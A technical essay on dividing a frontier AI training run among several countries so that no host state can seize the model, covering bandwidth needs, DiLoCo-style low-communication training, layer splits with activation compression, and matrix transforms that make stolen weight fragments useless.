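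The Emirates are reconsidering their planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It will probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These changes would reduce the damage from a missile, but they would not protect against seizure by the host state, because the Emirates would still host every site.

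War can also change who controls a site. The Modern War Institute suggests that China, if it invaded Taiwan, might try to capture the AI data centres in the south of the island intact. It considers an attack on Malaysia unlikely, but thinks China could press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access to data centres there. When choosing hosts, the parties to a split run should consider who might invade or coerce each one.

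### Four aims of a split

"Preventing seizure" can mean at least four things:

1. The host cannot obtain the model.
2. The host cannot complete the run.
3. The host cannot block the others from continuing.
4. The others can stop the host from continuing.

A design can achieve one of these and fail at another. In each case, a host seizes its site on day 50 of the example run, when half the work remains.

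In a layer split, site D might hold 13 of the model's 128 layers. A host state that seized the site would get about a tenth of the weights, which are useless without the rest. But if no other site had a copy of those 13 layers, the host could keep everyone else from having the complete model.

In a full-copy split, D's host could not finish the run in a reasonable time. The remaining work would take all four sites 50 days, so D, with a tenth of their combined computing power, would need 500. But the host would have the whole half-trained model and could use it immediately.

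If the host of site A seized its site in a full-copy split, it could not block the others, because B, C and D would have their own copies and half the computing power between them, enough to finish in another 100 days. But A's host could also finish in another 100 days, and nothing the others did at their own sites would stop it or slow it down.

Kill switches can also help a host that seizes its site. If every government could disable every site, as one reading of Forethought's proposal would allow, the others could stop that host, but it could block them by using its own switch first. Bostrom mentions a mechanism that would require several parties to agree before disabling hardware, which would prevent any single host from doing this.

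The aims can also conflict. One remedy Bostrom lists for other governments, if the United States broke its promises, is to seize the data centres on their own soil as a last resort. A split that leaves each site useless to its host would weaken that threat, even if the host could still switch the site off.

### Small hosts and large ones

The calculations for D and A assume that a host has only the chips at its site, which may be true of a small country with no other large data centres.

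A host with a small share of the run may still have plenty of chips elsewhere. The first phase of the Emirati campus is due to bring 200 megawatts online in 2026, according to The Straits Times. The example run needs only about 24 megawatts, so that phase alone would have roughly eight times the computing power of all four sites combined. If D's host had such a campus and moved a checkpoint there, it could in principle do the remaining 50 days of work in about 6. Setup would take time, and the extra chips would be less efficient at the same batch size. But even if the work took five times as long, the host would finish in a month, while the other three sites would need 56 days.

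The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, so it would be a much stronger host. Even if its site held half the chips in a run the size of the example, losing those chips would barely affect its ability to finish the run. The other parties would have to keep something else out of its reach, such as some of the model's layers.

A designer should measure a host by all the chips it could requisition at home, not by its share of the run. Limiting a site's computing power can stop a small host from finishing the run, but if the host is large, the split has to protect the model itself.

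## Checking that the network between countries can carry the run

A full-copy split works only if the network can carry the sites' gradients. A short formula gives the capacity needed. If a site sends b bits for each of N weights, once every H steps of T seconds, it sends on average

R = bN / (HT)

bits per second. Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, so H is 1. With 16-bit gradients, a trillion weights and steps of 25.9 seconds, each site in the example run sends about 620 gigabits per second. A company's internet connection might carry 10.

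The figure of 620 gigabits per second underestimates the bandwidth needed, because it spreads the transfer over the whole step. The gradients only become available during the backward pass, and the next step cannot start until the sites have combined them. If the chips were idle during the transfer and the parties accepted a 5 percent delay, the 16 terabits would have to cross in 1.3 seconds, which requires more than 12 terabits per second.

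Real systems fall between these figures because they can send one layer's gradients while calculating another's. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated this overlap for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, also assuming steps of 26 seconds. The sites needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Scaled up in proportion to its size, the example model would need about 800 gigabits per second.

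Distance is a much smaller problem than capacity. A signal crosses 10,000 kilometres of fibre in 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a 26-second step. The designer's main task is therefore to reduce b or increase H without making the model worse.

### DiLoCo: training alone and combining results later

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, increases H. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it at Google DeepMind from federated learning. One round works like this:

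1. All sites start from the same shared weights, w.
2. Each site i trains alone for H steps on its own data, using an ordinary optimizer of the Adam family. These are the inner steps, and they leave the site with its own weights, wᵢ.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, dᵢ = w − wᵢ. This difference is the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients to get d.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses d to update the shared weights:

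   u ← μu + d

   w ← w − α(d + μu)

6. Every site replaces its own weights with the new w and starts the next round.

Here u is a running memory of earlier rounds, μ sets how long the memory lasts (0.9 is common), and α is the outer learning rate. With μ = 0 and α = 1, step 5 averages the four sites' weights. In the 2023 experiments, this plain averaging worked poorly, and the version with memory did best.

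Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.500 and the four sites move it to 0.490, 0.480, 0.494 and 0.496. The outer gradients are 0.010, 0.020, 0.006 and 0.004, which average 0.010. In the first round u starts at zero, so it also becomes 0.010. With μ = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the new shared weight is 0.500 − 0.4 × (0.010 + 0.9 × 0.010), or 0.4924.

The case for DiLoCo is mostly empirical. Charles and colleagues point out that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual theory of optimization doesn't fully cover DiLoCo. In the main 2023 experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million weights and combined results every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation. Combining results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised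 perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

Another of these experiments matters to countries that want to keep their data at home. The researchers sorted the training text by content and gave each group of chips a different type. The final model was about as good as one trained with a random mixture in every group. But the largest model in the study had 400 million weights, and the model in the example has 2,500 times as many.

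DiLoCo also takes more memory, because it stores the shared weights and u in addition to each site's weights and Adam's two averages. At four bytes per number, this increases a complete checkpoint of one site from 12 terabytes to 20.

### Streaming DiLoCo: sending a piece at a time

Plain DiLoCo still sends the whole update in one burst while the chips wait. In the Llama 3 simulation, combining results every 100 steps cut the data sent 100-fold but the required capacity only about tenfold, from 324 gigabits per second to 34.

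Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and sent them at different times, which smooths out the traffic. They let the sites continue training during each transfer and merge the result a few steps later. They also rounded the outer gradients to 4 bits per weight before sending them, but added them at full precision.

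In a test on a one-billion-weight model with two replicas (copies trained in parallel), ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes over 250 billion tokens, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. Both models ended with a loss of 2.45. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300. The requirement stayed roughly constant as models grew because each training step took longer, leaving more time for the transfer.

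A team that builds its own version should probably include all three changes. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model of 1.5 billion weights with the overlap but without the fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the original paper's settings.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: learners and a synchronizer

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep pace with one another. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo drops this requirement (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, April 2026).

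A learner is a group of chips that holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. In a split run, each site could be one learner. The synchronizer runs the outer optimizer, whose arithmetic is simple enough to do on ordinary processors without AI chips.

Google divided its test models into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. The synchronizer updates one fragment per step, so it covers the whole model every 24 steps. It collects the fragment from the learners that are ready, waits briefly for slower ones if there is time, merges the versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. The learners keep training throughout and overwrite their own version when the new one arrives, normally within two steps. They can also keep training if one of them drops out, which affects how much harm a site can do by withdrawing.

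The merging rule needs attention when sites differ in size. Google weights each learner's contribution by

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

Suppose all four sites in the example take one step every 26 seconds, each on its own share of the batch. Site A processes five times as many tokens as D, so its contribution counts 25 times as much. A gets 74 percent of the total weight, B and C get 12 percent each, and D gets 3 percent. If every site instead used batches of the same size and A simply took more steps, the same rule would give 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent. The parties should agree on the weighting before the run, particularly if D's host joined so that its own data would shape the model. Google has not tested sites this unequal. In its tests, the slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, with some artificial variation added.

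Google also tested how far it could compress the outer gradients, using a model of 2 billion weights. Rounding them from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent, which made the model useless for most purposes.

### The example run recalculated

With 4-bit updates and 24 steps between exchanges of each fragment, the formula gives 4 × 10¹² / (24 × 25.9), or about 6.4 gigabits per second for each site. Each site sends one fragment per step, which has about 42 billion weights, or 167 gigabits. The following table applies the formula to several published settings.

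| What each site sends | Average rate in the example run |
|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients, every step | 620 gigabits per second |
| 16-bit updates, every 24 steps | 26 |
| 4-bit updates, every 24 steps (Decoupled DiLoCo) | 6.4 |
| 4-bit updates, every 100 steps (Streaming DiLoCo) | 1.5 |

We can check this estimate against Google's own simulation of a model with 5 billion weights, trained in one-second steps at eight data centres. To keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84. The example model is 200 times larger, its steps are 26 times longer, and it has four sites instead of eight. Scaling the 0.84 for these differences gives 5.6 gigabits per second, which is close to the estimate of 6.4.

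The figure of 6.4 rests on several simplifications:

- It counts one outgoing copy of each update. If M sites use a ring, each sends 2(M − 1)/M copies. For four sites that is 1.5 copies, or 9.6 gigabits per second.
- It assumes that the return traffic is equally small. A central synchronizer that sent back new weights at 16 bits would send 26 gigabits per second to every other site. With three other sites, that makes 77.
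- It leaves out encryption overhead, lost data and outages. It also assumes equal fragments, although the table that turns tokens into numbers forms one unusually large fragment in Google's models.

A connection of 20 gigabits per second at each site would leave a reasonable margin if the sites use a ring.

The sites would need more bandwidth if the model used only some of its weights for each token, because they would still have to synchronize every weight. Charles and colleagues simulated DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only a small part of them for each token. Under data parallelism, it needed 687 gigabits per second, more than twice as much as Llama 3. If the example model had ten times as many weights but used the same number per token, its computation would stay about the same, but its traffic would rise from 6.4 to 64 gigabits per second.

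Scaling up the run also adds traffic. A run with eight times the computation, roughly the scale of GPT-6 Astra, would have about 2.8 times as many weights if the developer increased model and data equally. It would also need shorter steps to finish in 100 days, because the best batch size grows more slowly than the dataset. These changes raise the traffic to about 30 gigabits per second, still far below what the example run needs with ordinary data parallelism.

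### How well it has worked in practice

In the most relevant real test, Google trained a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), gives the capacity between the regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 2 gigabits per second, the example run could still work if the sites exchanged each fragment about every 77 steps.

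The announcement says that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That comparison favors the new method. The paper calls it "somewhat contrived", because Google had reserved no extra capacity between the sites and anyone planning a large conventional run would do so. More usefully, the exchange fitted within a single training step, so training across the regions was about as fast as training in one place. However, all the sites were in one country and belonged to one company.

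Google reports average benchmark scores of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for data parallelism, a difference within the variation between runs. These scores closely match the paper's results for a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. In a separate comparison at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism on text overall but scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on images at every size. With much longer training, the smallest model overtook its conventional counterpart on both text and images. Decoupled DiLoCo does not seem to lose much quality, at least up to 9 billion weights.

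*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained that year across five countries on three continents. The run used up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips to train 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Groups of eight chips trained separately for about 38 minutes, then exchanged 8-bit updates over connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing when the run spanned continents and 96 percent when all were in the United States. Newer methods could recover much of the lost computing time by continuing to train during the exchange.

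During the run, fast connections also sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, which a formula for average traffic doesn't account for. Because one slow link holds up a whole ring, the team wrote a program that kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest. Before a split run starts, the parties should measure the actual routes for weeks, at all hours, rather than rely on the capacity a supplier advertises.

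The largest of these demonstrations is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and at least 70 participants did, with up to 20 contributing in each round. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results in 70 seconds, so their chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

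Covenant-72B compresses updates much further than Google's method. A participant sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per weight. The participant stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update. This technique, called error feedback, probably explains why 2-bit values worked here but failed in Google's test. With the same compression and 30 steps between exchanges, each site in the example run would send under 0.3 gigabits per second.

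The connection speeds reported for Covenant-72B don't match its reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving. At that sending speed, an update of 72 billion weights at 0.22 bits each would take over two minutes to send, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. The limits may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips, or the unit may be wrong. A designer should therefore rely on the compression ratio rather than the connection speeds.

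The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on almost twice as much data, scored 65.6 percent, but it did better on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (84.3 percent against 80.6). The models differed in their data and training recipes, so the scores show only that the method can produce a model in the same class as one from 2023.

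All these runs are far below frontier scale. By the usual rule of thumb, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, 250 times fewer than the example run and about 2,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra. INTELLECT-1 took about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found a similar gap of about 1,000 times between the largest internet-trained models of the time and the frontier. It also found that the computation used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, internet-trained models would reach the frontier in five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Governments that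 already have data centres would not face that shortage, so their main uncertainty is whether the methods still work on a model more than ten times larger than Covenant-72B.

### What each additional site costs

Low-communication training becomes less efficient as more sites train separately, because their weights drift apart between exchanges. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of up to 10 billion weights, with exchanges every 30 steps and 20 tokens per weight, the same ratio as in the example. The table compares DiLoCo's final loss with that of ordinary data parallelism. A negative number means DiLoCo did better.

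| Weights | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Small percentage differences in loss matter because even a slight reduction takes a lot of computation. According to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted for data parallelism, loss is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.095. With four replicas at 10 billion weights, the loss is 0.29 percent higher. Making up for that would take a model about 3 percent larger, trained on 3 percent more data. This requires about 6 percent more computation, or about six extra days in a 100-day run.

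Epoch AI's estimate is less favourable. Using the same research, it calculates that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as reducing the computation by a factor of 1.5. At that rate, four sites would need about 1.3 times the computation, which would add a month to the example run. Epoch AI's baseline is DiLoCo on a single site, which does slightly better than data parallelism and so makes the penalty look larger. Epoch AI also appears to apply the same penalty at every model size, although the measured penalty was much larger in small models. Six days therefore seems more accurate than a month, but only if the results at 10 billion weights hold for a model 100 times larger.

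DiLoCo's results might improve relative to data parallelism as models grow. DiLoCo steadily gained on data parallelism up to 2.4 billion weights, and the fitted curves predict that it should be ahead with four replicas once models reach 10 billion. The actual run at that size was slightly behind. The miss is too small to discredit the trend, but it is a good reason not to extend the curve to a trillion weights and count on an improvement. The parties could instead train a smaller model at the four sites first, and include a month's delay in the plan until they have the results.

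### Dedicated fibre instead

The alternative is to keep ordinary data parallelism and buy enough network capacity for it. Epoch AI studied this approach for a 10-gigawatt training run, using a design that connects 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each training step lasts about 4.8 seconds. To limit the delay to 5 percent of each step, the sites must exchange all their gradients within a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending 16 bits per weight takes most of the remaining time at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites.

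Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. The estimate assumes trenches along American highways at $53,000 per kilometre, so it does not apply to ocean crossings.

The MAREA cable between the United States and Spain can carry 200 terabits per second in total, so Epoch AI's design would need 30 such cables between each pair of neighbours. The example run would use only about 6 percent of one such cable's capacity, even at the 12 terabits per second needed when the chips wait for every transfer. Epoch AI assumes that one channel of light in a fibre carries 800 gigabits per second, so 16 channels would be enough for the example run.

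Low-communication training is therefore not necessary for a run of this size. With dedicated capacity, the sites could do ordinary training, which developers understand well at frontier scale, and avoid the penalty for separate replicas. But every step would depend on every site and on a few very fast links. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the parties could rent modest capacity on several cables that follow different routes, and a slow or broken link would not stop all the chips. Decoupled DiLoCo seems the better default for sites on different continents. Dedicated fibre makes more sense for neighbouring countries that can lay it over land.

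### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning puts less strain on the network than pretraining does. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts usually takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, and different sites can do it without communicating with each other. They only need to send back text. A billion tokens at four bytes each is 4 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the example model's weights.

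The sites that write the attempts also need fresh weights periodically, but they can tolerate a delay. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they use a version of the model that is often two to five steps old, so they can keep writing while new weights are in transit. A 10-gigabit connection would deliver the example model in about 27 minutes. If that were too slow, the training site could send compressed changes to the weights instead of the complete weights.

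Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect used this method on an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the weights. In a split run, this would let three of the four countries contribute most of their chips over fairly slow connections.

In the usual form of this arrangement, however, any of the four host states could still seize a working model, just as in a full-copy split. Every site that generates attempts needs a complete and nearly current copy of the weights, and the site that updates them also holds the optimizer state. To prevent this, the designer has to divide the model itself, which puts a different kind of traffic on the network.

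## Dividing the model so that no site holds all of it

DiLoCo and its successors all assume that each participant can hold a complete copy of the model, as Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) point out in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*. The synchronizer also holds a complete copy, so a host state that seizes only the synchronizer's machines still gets the model as trained so far.

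Most work on dividing a model so that no site holds all of it comes from Pluralis Research, a startup that wants volunteers to train models together over the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that in most such projects each computer downloads the entire model, and that Alexander Long of Pluralis set out to see whether a computer could train only a portion. The company's motive is commercial. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) argues that contributors can recover the cost of training only if none of them can leave with the model and use it for free. Governments that split a training run have much the same problem, but with a few large participants instead of hundreds of small ones.

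### How a layer split works

The whole model is a function F that turns text, X₀, into predictions. In a layer split, each site calculates one part of that function and passes the result on:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ)

F(X₀) = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(X₀))))

Here θᵢ is the weights at site i, and Xᵢ is the activations that site sends to the next one. In the example run, Xᵢ is 25,600 numbers per token. In the backward pass, the gradients for these activations return along the same route. The weights, their gradients and Adam's averages never leave the site.

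In the example, A could hold layers 1 to 64, B layers 65 to 90, C layers 91 to 115 and D layers 116 to 128. These shares follow the sites' computing power. The designer has little freedom to change them, because every token passes through every site and the slowest site limits the speed of the whole run. If each country held a quarter of the layers, D would do 25 percent of the work with 10 percent of the chips, and the run would take 250 days.

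A site's position in the sequence also determines what data it handles. The first site reads the training text, and the last needs the correct next tokens to calculate the loss. The sites in between receive only activations, at least without compression. A full-copy split lets a country train on its own records at home, but when the model itself is divided, all data enters at the first site.

Distance between the sites slows training only slightly. Because the sites work on many portions of the batch at once, the delay adds time only at the start of a step, when the first portion has to reach D, and at the end, when the last has to get back to A. At 40 milliseconds per crossing, those six crossings take about a quarter of a second, or 1 percent of a 26-second step.

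An uncompressed layer split also makes the same updates as a single data centre would, apart from rounding. DiLoCo changes the training method, so it may not work at a trillion weights. The problems with a layer split would mainly be in engineering, and developers already use pipeline parallelism at large scale inside data centres. Meta used it, along with other methods, to train Llama 3 on 16,384 chips.

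### The traffic at each border

The example run processes 20 trillion tokens in 8.64 million seconds, or about 2.3 million tokens per second. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take 51,200 bytes, so each of the three borders between sites carries 119 gigabytes, or about 950 gigabits, of forward traffic per second. The gradients need the same capacity in the other direction. B and C each have two borders, so each sends and receives twice as much as A or D.

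This is about one and a half times what each site sends under ordinary data parallelism, and it is harder to reduce. In a full-copy split, the sites can train alone for 24 or 100 steps before they exchange anything, but in a layer split, no site can process a token until the previous site has sent its activations. The only way to cut the traffic in a layer split is therefore to make each message smaller.

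Larger models have less trouble with this. Doubling a model's width doubles how many numbers cross the border for each token, but it quadruples the weights in each layer and therefore the computation. Epoch AI calls this the square-cube law. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on Pluralis's training system, derives the ratio for a stage, the group of layers that one participant holds. With L layers of width d, the computation per token grows with L × d² and the traffic with d, so the ratio of computation to traffic grows with L × d.

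Their own model had a width of 5,120 and 8.6 billion weights split across seven stages. Site D, the smallest in the example, would do about 17 times as much computation per number sent as one of those stages. A chip that is too fast for its connection when training a small model can therefore be well matched to the same connection when training a large one.

Total traffic still rises as runs grow, but more slowly than computation. Suppose the parties wanted eight times as much computation as in the example, and increased weights and data by a factor of 2.8 each. If depth and width grew together, width would rise by a factor of 1.4. Traffic would then be four times as high (2.8 × 1.4), or 3.8 terabits per second in each direction.

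### Compressing the activations

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), a Pluralis paper first known as *Protocol Models*, presents a way to shrink the activations about a hundredfold. Ordinary compression works badly on activations. When sites compress gradients for data parallelism, their errors partly average out, but an error in the activations goes straight into the next site's calculations, and later layers can amplify it. In one of the paper's tests, three standard methods (keeping only the largest values, rounding, and a low-rank approximation) all failed to train a model at or near this level of compression.

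The Pluralis method relies on the fact that a layer adds its result to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing the list. What leaves layer 64 is the list the token started with plus everything that 64 layers have added. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these additions to lie in one small subspace, which means that a few basic patterns, in different proportions, are enough to describe them. For a hundredfold saving in the example, there would be 256 patterns, which form the columns of a matrix U. If X is the token's current list and E is a fixed part of its starting list, the sender calculates

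Z = (X − E)U

and sends the 256 numbers in Z instead of 25,600. The receiver looks up E and restores the original:

X = ZUᵀ + E

Nothing is lost, because X − E was already in the subspace. The drawback is that the layers can add only what fits the patterns. A modified optimizer keeps the weights within this limit, and the system adjusts the patterns slightly every 500 steps or so.

To look up E, every site has to know which token it is processing. With this compression, all four sites could therefore read the training text and, later, users' conversations.

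In the most relevant experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion weights on 64 chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. They never put consecutive stages in the same region, so every handover crossed a slow link of 60 to 350 megabits per second. With compression, the model trained as fast as one in a single region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Training over the slow links without compression was 13 times slower. In a separate test with 640 million weights and 12 billion tokens, the model trained with compression had a perplexity of 12.53, slightly better than an ordinary model's 12.61.

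Janson and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. They trained models of 150 million to 1 billion weights, and at only 4- to 8-fold compression the loss was 8 to 15 percent higher than without compression. They were promoting a rival method, which lets each border learn its own patterns, and may have tuned the Pluralis method less carefully. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that others outside the company have replicated the method on a model with a billion weights. But the two sets of results differ too much at similar model sizes for a designer to count on hundredfold compression without testing it.

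The rival method did better, with a loss 1.4 to 2.0 percent higher at 8-fold compression. By the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted, making up for even that increase would take a third to a half more computation, which would add more than a month to the example run. Janson and colleagues also tried 16-fold compression. The loss rose by no more than about 3 percent, but the billion-weight model's average score on four tests fell from 44 percent to under 33, close to the 31 or so expected from guessing. Tests of compression for a split run should therefore measure more than the loss.

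The table compares the layer split with the full-copy methods. Its last column assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same width with ten times as many weights, of which it still uses a trillion for each token.

| Design | Example run (gigabits per second) | With ten times the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies, ordinary data parallelism | 620 | 6,200 |
| Full copies, Decoupled DiLoCo | 6.4 | 64 |
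| Layer split, no compression | 950 | 950 |
| Layer split, 8-fold compression | 120 | 120 |
| Layer split, 100-fold compression | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The figures for full copies are per site, and those for the layer split are per border in each direction. Adding experts doesn't increase the layer split's traffic, because weights stay where they are. For the very sparse models that many developers now prefer, a layer split with strong compression would need less capacity than Decoupled DiLoCo.

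Governments may not need compression. Two channels of light at 800 gigabits per second would carry the uncompressed traffic in one direction, and a modern ocean cable has room for hundreds. Volunteers with home internet connections don't have that option, so Pluralis had to find a way to compress the traffic. For a run this expensive, leasing the channels is probably cheaper than training for an extra month, and it avoids risking the model's quality on a disputed method.

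### What Pluralis has trained

Pluralis has tested its system in three public runs. In the first, Node0, 303 participants with about 1,700 consumer graphics chips trained a model of 7.5 billion weights for just over three weeks in 2025, according to Snewin. The run processed 36 billion tokens, which is few for a model of that size. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the most recent run, a systems test in September 2026 with a 13-billion-weight model and 62 billion tokens.

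The most informative run was Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues describe. It trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Volunteers' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Several machines held each stage of the model, so the others could take over when one left. The training loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run, and the system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre with Nvidia H100 chips.

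At that efficiency, the example run would take about 160 days instead of 100. A split between data centres should do better. Pluralis had volunteers' machines keep nothing between the forward and backward passes so that they would be easy to replace. Each machine therefore had to repeat its forward pass, which adds about a third to the computation. Activations also went through a relay instead of directly from one stage to the next. Four governments with reliable data centres wouldn't need either precaution.

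The run is weaker evidence about whether a model can stay divided among parties that don't trust each other. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and allowed volunteers only into the five in between, where it also had its own machines. A snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard during the run shows the company supplying 92 percent of the computing power. Pluralis also stored the stages' checkpoints. It could therefore have assembled the full weights at any time, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses them.

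Engineers normally want all checkpoints in one place so that they can restart quickly and test the model as it develops. In a split run, this would give the whole model to whoever hosts the storage. Each site would instead have to save its own layers, and the parties would have to test the model by sending questions through all four sites.

Training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 4,700 times fewer than the example run and 19 times fewer than Covenant-72B, the largest model that volunteers have trained with full copies.

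### Dividing a model by its experts

Another way to divide the weights is to use a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Epoch AI mentions two research systems, learning@home and SPES, that place different experts on different machines. In a split run, each country could hold some of the experts in every layer.

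Placing experts at different sites creates far more long-distance traffic than splitting the model by layer. A token might need an expert in another country at every layer, and the result would have to come back before the next layer could start. If the example model had experts in all 128 layers, spread over the sites in proportion to their computing power, site A would send about 60 terabits per second in the forward pass alone, even with only one expert per token. Each token would also make dozens of international round trips instead of three one-way crossings.

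Splitting a layer's experts across countries also creates a security problem. Every expert depends on parts that all tokens use, such as the router. If each site keeps a copy of those parts, a host that seizes one site might have a model that still works, though less well. Keeping all of a layer's experts in the same country seems better for a split run.

### Pieces that fit together only for a moment

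A layer split protects the model only if nobody collects all the pieces. Long and colleagues worry about a participant in a volunteer network who leaves and rejoins under new names, copying a different stage each time. For a split run, the more likely collector is an intelligence service that steals A's layers one month and B's the next. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models to make such a collection useless.

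Suppose site A's last operation multiplies its numbers by a matrix V, and site B's first operation multiplies what arrives by a matrix U. From time to time, one of the sites generates a random invertible matrix T and shares it with the other. Both then change their weights:

V ← VT

U ← T⁻¹U

The two matrices multiply to VTT⁻¹U = VU, so the whole model behaves as before. The sites then delete T.

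If V and U were single numbers instead of matrices, V might be 3 and U might be 2, making their product 6. After a transform with T = 5, V is 15 and U is 0.4. After a second transform with T = 0.1, V is 1.5 and U is 4. The product is 6 both times. But a thief who copied V after the first transform and U after the second would have 15 and 4, whose product is 60.

To repair the mismatch, the thief needs the product of all the transforms applied between the two thefts, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Here it is the single number 0.1. In the example run it would have 25,600 rows and 25,600 columns, or 655 million unknown numbers.

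Transformers make the thief's task harder still. Each layer adds to its input, so the transforms at a site's two borders become mixed in the same weights, and the thief cannot match the site to one neighbour at a time. But participants know the latest transform at their own border, so pieces that are one transform apart can still fit together. Long and colleagues conclude that a thief needs every stage from within three consecutive moments, where a moment is the time between two transforms.

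They give approximate odds for this. Let p be the thief's share of all computers, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of moments (here a count, not a matrix). The chance of success is about

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

If a thief controls a thousandth of the computers, and the model is split into ten stages with ten copies of each, the chance of the thief collecting the whole model over a million moments is less than one in a billion. Without the transforms, the same thief would almost certainly collect all of it.

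### What the transforms cost, and how hard they are to undo

Computers must be able to apply the transforms thousands of times without building up rounding errors. Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. At 32-bit precision, applying 10,000 transforms to two small trained models changed their perplexity by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, the models eventually became unusable unless the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights and applied the transforms to that copy.

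For a finished model of a billion weights, with a transform every 30 seconds, the reported overhead was 3 percent more delay, 0.1 percent more network traffic and 10 percent more chip memory. In training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6 percent to the time and less than 1 percent to the memory. GPT-2 models of three sizes, trained this way on 1.9 billion tokens, all reached a final loss within 0.01 of ordinary training.

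The training experiments used Muon, a newer optimizer, instead of Adam. After a rotation mixes the weights, Adam's averages of squared gradients no longer match them. The parties to the example run would have to agree, before they start, to switch to Muon or a similar optimizer.

The extra work looks manageable at the scale of the example. Applying a transform every 100 steps would mean one every 43 minutes. Each matrix would be 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which is tiny compared with the activations. Generating it would take roughly 100 seconds on the type of chip that Long and colleagues used, because the work grows with the cube of the width, but a site could do this in advance. A thief would have to copy all four sites' layers within about two hours.

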